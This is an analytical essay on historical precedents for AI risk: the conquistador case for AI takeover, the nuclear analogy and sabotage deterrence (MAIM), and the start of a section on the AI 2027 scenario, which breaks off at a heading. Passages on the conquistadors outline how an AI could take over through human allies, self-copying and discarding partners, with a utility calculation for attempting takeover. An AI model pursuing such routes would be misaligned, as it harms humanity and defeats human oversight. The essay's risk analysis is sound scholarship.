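Between 1519 and 1533, small groups of Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, with a great deal of local help. Because these conquests happened, they can support conclusions that no film can. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), uses them to dispute the common assumption that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, and so would need almost godlike powers if it started out in a laboratory with hardly any money.

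His argument has four premises:

1. Small forces have taken control of very large societies within a few years.
2. Their advantages in technology, experience and cunning were real but modest.
3. They succeeded while knowing little about the places they invaded and while fighting among themselves.
4. An AI could have advantages over people at least as large as theirs.

If all four hold, an AI might take over without overwhelming superiority. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked from Wikipedia articles, and he acknowledges that a few case studies cannot prove anything about AI.

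### The numbers and dates

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. Kokotajlo gives him about 500 men and 13 horses, while a textbook page, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Either force was small compared with the population of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for months. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in the summer of 1520, but he besieged and captured the city the following year.

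Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. Kokotajlo and *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (Hennessy 1993) both count 168 Spaniards at Cajamarca in 1532, when they captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom for him, executed him in 1533 and took Cuzco, the Inca capital, the same year.

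"Within a few years" is therefore right for the capitals, but controlling the surrounding lands took much longer. An Inca government held out at Vilcabamba until 1572, and the Spaniards needed forty years of guerrilla war to subdue Yucatán. In the discussion under a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo replies that he thinks the date that matters is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences arrive decades later. That is a sensible way to think about AI too, although historians would struggle to date that point even for Mexico.

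### How large was the Spanish advantage?

Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords, that their guns took about two minutes to reload, and that some of them gave up metal armour for the padded cloth the Aztecs wore. Hennessy confirms the point about armour and adds that Spanish weapons became much less effective once the initial shock wore off.

Kokotajlo then asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that the Spaniards had a second advantage, which he guesses was experience. They had been invading islands and coasts in the Caribbean for a generation. Pizarro consulted Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had heard nothing about the Aztecs'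 defeat, and Atahualpa's followers walked unarmed into the ambush.

Japan's experience in the 1850s fits this explanation. Its rulers followed world events through Dutch traders at Nagasaki and knew that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853. Japan had to open its ports, but no foreigner captured its government. Japan was also more unified than the Aztec or Inca empire, so better information may not have been what saved it.

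The technological gap may have been wider than Kokotajlo allows. Armies in Europe and Asia had used horses, iron weapons and disciplined close-order infantry for well over a thousand years, and the Aztecs and Incas met them all at once. Cortés also had thirteen small warships built for the lake around Tenochtitlan, and Kokotajlo came to think these might have been necessary for victory. If the gap was that wide, the conquests are better evidence of what a large military lead can do than of what a modest one can.

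Before reading a long history of both conquests, Kokotajlo published predictions about what he would conclude, with probabilities for most of them. For example, he gave an 80 percent probability that he would decide Cortés would have had more than a one-in-ten chance of success without disease, and he later marked that prediction correct. This was an unusually open way to test his views, but he judged the results himself, and the book was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, traces to Prescott a tradition in which brave, resourceful Europeans drive the action while Indigenous people play minor parts. Anyone who tests a theory of Spanish cunning against Prescott will probably find support for it. Kokotajlo later read more, and said in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*,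 that his overall opinion had not changed.

### Disease and the Portuguese case

Hennessy calls disease the key factor. He cites estimates that Mexico's population fell by about 92 percent, from 25 million before the conquest to 1.9 million by 1580, and Peru's by about 85 percent, from 10 million in 1530 to 1.5 million by 1590. Some estimates of the starting populations are much lower, but historians agree that the losses were catastrophic.

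Most of those decades came after the capitals had fallen, so the totals are better evidence of how Spain kept its conquests than of how it won them. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months, and it also killed many of Cortés's allies. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, arrived before the conquest. It killed the previous emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and two of the emperor's surviving sons fought a civil war over the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won that war when Pizarro arrived.

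An epidemic that kills nine-tenths of a society may destroy far more than nine-tenths of its power to resist, because it also kills commanders, stops harvests and leaves successions in dispute. One can defend the precedent by pointing out that invaders outnumbered ten thousand to one would still be outnumbered a thousand to one after disease killed 90 percent of the defenders, but this counts only the lost soldiers.

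Kokotajlo's main reply is the case of a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies already had gunpowder and sometimes had more cannon than he did, and no new plague weakened them. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year, and he secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. He did take Goa and Malacca, which were remarkable victories for so small a force.

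Afonso's victories show that a small force can win a great deal without help from disease, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without it, because Afonso was attempting something easier. Ships could supply and defend a port, and an inland empire could survive losing one. A commenter under the follow-up post describes the Portuguese as a very minor power in India who held some disputed territory at its edges and achieved even less in China. The Portuguese case is a good precedent for an AI that gains control of a valuable chokepoint, such as a payment system, but a weaker one for an AI that governs the world.

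### The allies

At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by the estimates Kokotajlo uses, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. So the two armies may have been about the same size, and Spaniards made up roughly one percent of Cortés's. Dyck considers it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated a huge empire.

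The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state east of the capital. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, credits its people with providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land, food and a safe place to retreat to, and considers the conquest impossible without such help. Tlaxcala had kept its independence from the Aztecs for decades, so Cortés found a strong and organized opposition already there. Its forces fought him in September 1519 and then joined him, before he saw Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo's summary is wrong to describe Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling and to put the alliance after Cortés's flight from the capital.

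The historian Matthew Restall made this case to a wide audience in 2003. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarizes his view that the conquest was in many ways a civil war between Indigenous peoples. A less friendly review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complains that Restall sometimes attacks myths few readers still believe, but this does not undermine his account of the allies. In the 2021 edition he regretted even the phrase "native allies", since local leaders had often arranged the alliances themselves. From Tlaxcala's perspective, the Spanish were useful foreigners it had recruited for its own war.

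Kokotajlo's argument can accommodate all this, and the version in his talk is stronger for doing so. In the talk, he describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the winner persuades people to obey and uses each victory to gain allies for the next battle. The AI equivalent could begin without the AI owning any robots. Two groups of humans would be in conflict, and one would have AI advisers. That group would win, and by the end the advisers would be giving the orders.

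Carballo argues that the Spaniards, who were one percent of the army, ended up ruling the rest because the two sides understood the alliance differently. A dominant city in Mexico normally taxed its subjects and left their rulers and gods alone, so the Tlaxcalans expected something similar, but Spain wanted direct control. The Spaniards later broke treaties they had signed, and with the Aztecs gone, their partners had no easy way to enforce them. Disease worsened this commitment problem by continuing to kill the allies while ships brought more Spaniards, at least 200,000 by the end of the century. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that disease may have mattered most at this stage. Tlaxcala did gain something from its bargain, keeping some self-government for the rest of the century.

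An AI would need equivalent conditions. Copying itself onto more computers could serve the same purpose as the Spanish ships. Its human partners would also have to either not notice that it was ceasing to need them or be unable to prevent it.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. Three men from one corner of Europe conquered widely within a few decades, which seems unlikely to be luck, and he says the conquistadors did not have many failures. Before looking for a third case, he also predicted that one would exist, and he found Afonso in about twenty minutes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because history has many conquerors and a search for another success would probably have found one even if most expeditions had failed.

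Many Spanish expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León sailed to Florida in 1521, and the Calusa killed him. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a settlement on the coast of Georgia in 1526, but sickness and attacks soon destroyed it. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed 300 men in Florida in 1528. The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World* recounts that they lost 50 men on the way north and built five rafts to escape. The expedition ended in shipwreck near Galveston. Hernando de Soto went looking for another Peru in 1539 with more than 600 men, and died beside the Mississippi without finding one.

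Other Spanish expeditions failed, even near the time and place of the famous victories. History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?* notes that Pizarro led two failed expeditions before the one that succeeded. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, but he lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival had got there first. Pedro de Valdivia could not conquer the Araucanians of southern Chile, who kept their independence until the 1880s.

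The success rate depends on which of these expeditions one counts. The last row of the table adds another success, Jiménez de Quesada's conquest of the Chibchas in what is now Colombia.

| Cases counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, and Pizarro in 1532 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Also Pizarro's two earlier attempts and Alvarado's in 1534 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Also Ponce de León, Ayllón, Narváez, de Soto, Valdivia and Quesada | 3 | 11 | 27% |

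A complete list would include more successes and more failures. Kokotajlo reasonably replies that some of the failed expeditions starved because they found no empire to take. An AI would not have that difficulty. But this does not explain the failures against the Araucanians and the Chichimecs of northern Mexico, who were there to be conquered. The Chichimecs fought the Spaniards for forty years until Spain turned to conciliation.

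The failures also bear on his explanation, because De Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru and Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains. They had horses, steel and more experience than almost anyone alive, and they still failed. In the pattern Hennessy describes, centralized farming empires fell quickly, while scattered and mobile peoples held out for centuries. An empire has a ruler to capture, a tax system to take over and subjects who may resent both. The modern world resembles southern Chile in having no single ruler, but it resembles Tenochtitlan in that a few companies run much of its computing and whole countries depend on electricity grids.

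A low success rate for AI takeover attempts would be only partly reassuring. If twenty AIs tried independently, each with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Spain could withstand many failures because each cost the Crown little and others were willing to try again. But AI attempts would probably not be independent, since people who caught one would tighten their defences against the next.

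### Which past should one count?

The table is a small example of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes of past events, the classes have different base rates, and no rule of probability determines which to use. Writers on AI disagree about which expeditions to include, and some don't think the arrival of AI resembles a conquest at all.

| Precedent | Forecast it suggests | What would have to be true of AI |
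|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests | A small party takes control | It seeks control, finds divided opponents and can later drop its allies |
| Economic integration | Both sides grow richer in peace | It needs what people can offer, and the same laws bind both |
| A new generation | Control passes gradually and mostly kindly | It inherits human values and cares about its predecessors |
| One species displacing another | Humans lose their resources or die out | It is far more capable, wants the same resources and has no reason to bargain |

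Matthew Barnett and Robin Hanson base their case for trade on the precedent of economic integration. When China opened to world trade after 1978, hundreds of millions of workers joined the global economy. Many countries gained, some factory towns elsewhere suffered badly, and no conquest followed. The peace depended partly on Chinese workers and foreign firms needing each other. Cheap copies of an AI could end that mutual need, as in the example of the plumber.

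Every generation also hands over its companies, armies and governments to its children, and hardly anyone calls this a takeover. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared future machines to children, calling them our "mind children". Parents can usually rely on their children because they share genes and years of upbringing, and because the old keep their savings and legal rights while power changes hands over decades. Language models absorb a lot of human culture from their training text, but that doesn't guarantee that they will care about us, and they may gain power much faster than children do.

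The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers to compare humans with gorillas, whose survival now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species. Humans did not need to hate gorillas to take their forests. But gorillas could not negotiate with us or own property, and they did not design us. The last difference also weakens the conquest analogy. Moctezuma could not have trained Cortés, run him through thousands of tests or made him forget what he had learned. Developers can do all of these things to an AI while it is still weak, but they may not do them well enough.

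Averaging the precedents doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 40 percent if AI is like the conquistadors, 90 percent if it is like a rival species, and 2 percent if it is like a trading partner or a new generation. With equal weights, the average is about 34 percent. If the trading partner and the new generation get 40 percent of the weight each and the other two get 10 percent each, the average falls to about 15 percent. The history is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the forecaster's opinion about which causes apply to AI. It is usually more productive to argue directly about those causes, such as how long AIs will need human labour.

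### From possible to probable

Kokotajlo claims that small forces can "occasionally" conquer large regions, and the Spanish conquests support this. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards won without starting out more powerful than all their opponents combined. Even if disease and the Tlaxcalans were mostly responsible for the victories, the Spaniards still ended up in control, and a future AI might also find an epidemic, a civil war or an ambitious ally to exploit.

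Whether an AI would try to take over is a separate question. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that many classic arguments about AI risk assume that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice is much more complicated. Kokotajlo's precedent concerns AIs that would not find takeover easy. Suppose such an AI values success at 1, failure at 0, and continued cooperation at 0.4. It should attempt a takeover only if it expects to succeed more than 40 percent of the time, a higher rate than the conquistadors achieved in the longest list above.

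Cortés took great risks. He had defied his governor and faced arrest if he went back, and he came close to losing his whole force more than once. The men who sailed with him had chosen a dangerous trade in the hope of gold. An AI might be more patient, or developers might train it in a way that makes it equally reckless, and the history of the conquests isn't evidence either way. The conquests are a good reason to put the probability of takeover by a small party above zero, but we can't use them to estimate that probability for AI.

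## The atomic bomb as a precedent for AI

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Over the following decades, governments raced to build larger arsenals, threatened one another with them, and signed treaties to limit them. Writers on AI draw on different parts of this history. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, to win the race to develop advanced AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to contain the dangers of AI. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not turning nuclear fuel into weapons.

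### Forty-three attempts to draw lessons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works that mentioned AI together with nuclear terms such as "arms control", then checked their reference lists for more. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI.

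Some of these works study the years just before and after the bomb was built. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers can't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because the main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Other scholars examine the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

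A larger share of the literature concerns later periods. Some scholars borrow Cold War ideas about deterrence and arms races. Others look to the IAEA and arms treaties as models for international agreements on AI, though most of them stress that software is hard to inspect. Hatz's remaining problem area is domestic safety regulation. Scholars recommend, for example, that AI developers be required to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators are.

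Critics of comparing AI to the atomic bomb object that the bomb is one kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to detect, and that governments don't agree on AI's risks as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies well-developed concepts, provides warnings, and makes bold proposals respectable. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which is a warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead.

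Hatz's selection rules favour this conclusion, because a search that requires a nuclear case and a recommendation will mostly find authors who thought the case was instructive. Her review is therefore better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how well it works. She also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. But discovering this takes a lot of knowledge about AI, and someone with that knowledge might have rejected the policy without thinking about the bomb.

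### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), one of the most ambitious proposals in the review. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have ensured its own destruction by attacking the other.

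The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate every other state. Rivals could not rely on that state's promise to hold back (a commitment problem), so they would sabotage its AI project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should attempt such a project. Attacks would escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to strikes on targets unrelated to AI. States have used such sabotage before, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

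MAIM relies on sabotage because the usual nuclear threat, retaliation, may not be available. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with a formula from nuclear strategy. Suppose a state could win a prize worth V by destroying its enemy's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. The attack costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, the enemy's retaliation does damage D. Attacking is worthwhile only if

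V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose a state loses 1 unit by attacking and 100 more from retaliation if the attack fails. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102 units to justify attacking. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and the chance of success falls to 5 percent, the prize must be worth more than 1,920. A state with a secure arsenal can therefore wait safely. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate once the winner has finished, so waiting doesn't protect it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals would act earlier, while they could still damage the unfinished project.

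Nuclear deterrence has worked best when each side could see the other's forces, enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back, both sides knew which act would bring retaliation, and the threat was believable. Critics of MAIM have questioned whether AI meets any of these conditions.

### Seeing what a rival has

States can use satellites to count missile silos and bombers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI in the same way, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), fears that states would watch chips and data centres and miss advances in software. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less hardware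 than its American rivals. A state could also mistake a new national cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence.

Even good spies would raise many false alarms if bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is such a bid, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm about 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of harmless projects. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds of a real bid from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of about 16 percent. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about five times out of six.

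In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states to accept inspections. David Abecassis had already found a problem with this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish a rival that crosses the line, but it needs those inspections to know when the rival has crossed it. To avoid this circularity, the state would have to threaten something else, such as targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and other states would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

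### Surviving an attack

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list the ability to retaliate after a first strike, as a missile submarine can, among seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) work. They think it's unclear whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has this feature. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because the aim is to disable a project before it succeeds. If so, each state's ability to disable a rival's project has to survive, rather than its ability to retaliate.

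Proponents of deterrence through sabotage believe states can already sabotage rivals' AI projects. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. MIRI is more doubtful. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can return to an earlier saved copy of their model. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen players sabotage each other's AI projects while both sides carried on more slowly. These exercises are weak evidence about real states because the players invent the events, but they describe an outcome that is neither peace nor deterrence.

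MAIM also requires states to leave their projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, but weak security also makes theft easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies made their projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

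### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but AI improves a little at a time. The main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state could approach it with each new model doing slightly more of the work, and no single step would seem to justify a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI companies already depend on AI agents to write code. According to MIRI, a state that waited for a full recursion might have almost no time to respond.

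Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can deter rivals even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that cut off the electricity, while a company could move from assisted to fully automated AI research without outsiders knowing. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in data centres. Other states could monitor that more easily, but stopping there would delay some of AI's benefits.

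### Carrying out the threat

A state that attacked an American data centre would risk a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to attacking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that leaders might take such a risk again if a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

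Even a believable threat of sabotage might not be severe enough to deter a state. Suppose the state values dominance at 100, its AI project costs 10, and sabotage stops the project with probability s. The attempt's expected value is 100(1 − s) − 10, which is positive unless sabotage works at least 90 percent of the time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, similarly argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses essentially what a successful attack would have taken from it.

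If each successful attack also did 100 units of damage elsewhere, sabotage would deter the state once its chance of success exceeded 45 percent. MIRI calls this deterrence by punishment and considers it far more likely to escalate than merely denying the rival its goal. Threats could be even less effective if governments let AI make the decisions, since language models in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) de-escalated after only a quarter of their opponents' nuclear-level actions.

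Hendrycks and Khoja believe that MAIM could help even if it failed to stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily to protect its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They also play down the parallel with MAD, calling it "pedagogical", and liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent suggests a less peaceful future than MAD does. Years of sabotage did not stop the programme, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

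Other strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. Nuclear stability depended on two conditions: neither superpower could protect itself completely, and neither could lose everything in a surprise attack. MAIM copies the first condition and resilience the second, so a government can't decide from the analogy alone whether to protect its data centres or leave them exposed.

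### Listing likenesses and differences

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, offered a simple check on analogies in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. An official should first write down what people know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming, and then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

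One example of a misleading precedent is the American swine flu scare of 1976. A new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them, which reminded officials of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 could have included that the new virus had not spread beyond the camp, and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu.

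Applying the first step to MAIM reveals a large presumption, that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, because in 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal what it had not built. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, whose model explained why a machine and humanity might fight, argued in 2025 that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still retaliate and would have much less reason to start a war beforehand.

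A short version of the second step might look like this:

| | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Both need inputs that few countries can make | Better software can reduce the need for chips |
| Copying | Secrets about both can leak | A copied file can contain a whole working AI |
| Ownership | Governments see both as strategic | Private companies build most advanced AI |
| Civilian use | Both have peaceful uses | AI has no clear boundary between peaceful and harmful uses |
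| Verification | Both involve large, visible facilities | A building does not show what the AI inside can do |
| Control | Both could cause a catastrophe by accident | A bomb can't pursue aims of its own |

Critics of the analogy disagree even about the similarities. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider materials the one important similarity, because a large model needs advanced chips just as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), think chips are a poor equivalent of these materials. A few companies dominate chip manufacturing today, but smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends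 on how good it is.

The clearest difference is that civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run an ordinary power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so a treaty can allow the reactor and forbid enrichment to that level. The same AI model might help one user design a medicine and another make a nerve poison. Once a company releases a model openly, users can copy it without limit and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. A treaty between governments would also have to bind private companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

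How well the nuclear precedent applies to verification is more debatable. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that has been managed successfully under nuclear treaties, if they focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in time. However, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little once someone has leaked a finished model.

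Which similarities and differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter depends on what someone wants to learn from the comparison. Counting them isn't enough. Klyman and Piliero list ten of each, yet conclude that the differences matter more. The copying of AI models could ruin a plan to keep AI out of certain countries, but it matters less to a state looking for the enormous data centre its rival needs to train the next model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is therefore too quick to call nuclear policy a "satisfactory template". The history it describes depends on each side's assured ability to retaliate, and MAIM exists because that ability might disappear.

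### How leaders used Korea to think about Vietnam

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used government records and interviews to study the American decisions to fight in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he found that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers relied on historical analogies in private as well as in public, and that the Korean War influenced them most. This is evidence against the view that precedents don't matter because politicians decide first and look for a historical parallel afterwards.

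The Korean War helps explain how Johnson's government fought in Vietnam as well as why it chose to fight. In 1950 the United States stopped a communist invasion of South Korea, but China joined the war when American troops approached its border. Johnson's government expected to save South Vietnam in a similar way, and it chose gradual bombing over heavier attacks that might have brought China in again. Leaders who only wanted an excuse for war would not have needed such a detailed lesson. Khong's evidence can't completely separate reasoning from persuasion, since advisers also try to persuade one another in private.

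The leaders Khong studied used analogies badly. In 1964 the diplomat George Ball gave his colleagues what amounted to a list of differences between Korea and Vietnam. Unlike South Vietnam, South Korea had had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and North Korea had invaded it openly. Ball's objections did not change the policy. Khong drew on psychology to explain such failures. People use an analogy to define a situation, judge the stakes and choose a remedy, and then tend to interpret new facts in its terms.

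Anyone who sees AI as the new atomic bomb will probably see a race between states, with dominance at stake and a new Manhattan Project as the remedy. This view leaves out a danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new, which is that the winner could lose control of what it built.

### Predicting, suggesting and persuading

People use the bomb to predict what will happen with AI, to suggest what to do about it, and to persuade others to take it seriously. Prediction needs the closest analogy, because the causes have to match. There has been only one nuclear revolution, so it can't provide a meaningful base rate. Even the apparent success of nuclear deterrence is uncertain, and Rendall and colleagues criticize states for acting as if it will work forever because it has not failed so far. A forecast that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) will keep the peace because mutual assured destruction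 (MAD) did would therefore rest on a single case that is still in progress.

An analogy that only suggests options can be much looser. Klyman and Piliero write that during the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. They suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. They also recommend copying a naval agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea, so that countries would warn each other about AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Both ideas could be good even if AI is nothing like a bomb, but they need arguments that don't depend on the analogy. One difficulty, described in Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety cooperation (also covered in Hatz's review), is that countries need a great deal of trust to share complex safety technology, because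 explaining it can reveal secrets.

When people use the atomic bomb to persuade others about AI, its emotional force can matter more than any similarity between the two. In 2023, leading AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can learn from the comparison how worried the signatories are, but it is not independent evidence that AI could cause extinction. Khong's findings suggest that such comparisons may also affect the people who make them. Officials who invoke the Manhattan Project to win a larger budget may then run their own project the same way, in secret and against a rival, without asking whether the rival wants to race.

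## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

A forecaster who finds no close precedent for advanced AI can instead write out one possible future in detail. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column in The Star, called it "a detailed fictional scenario". The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy and hopes the events never happen.

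The lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover and later worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports, among other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new project as a sequel to that scenario. The 2021 scenario's success is some evidence of skill, but people may remember it because it did well, and a fair test would include other scenarios from the same year. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, who tops a forecasting leaderboard at RAND, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

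The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and started again. They drew on trends in AI, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis.

### The story and its two endings

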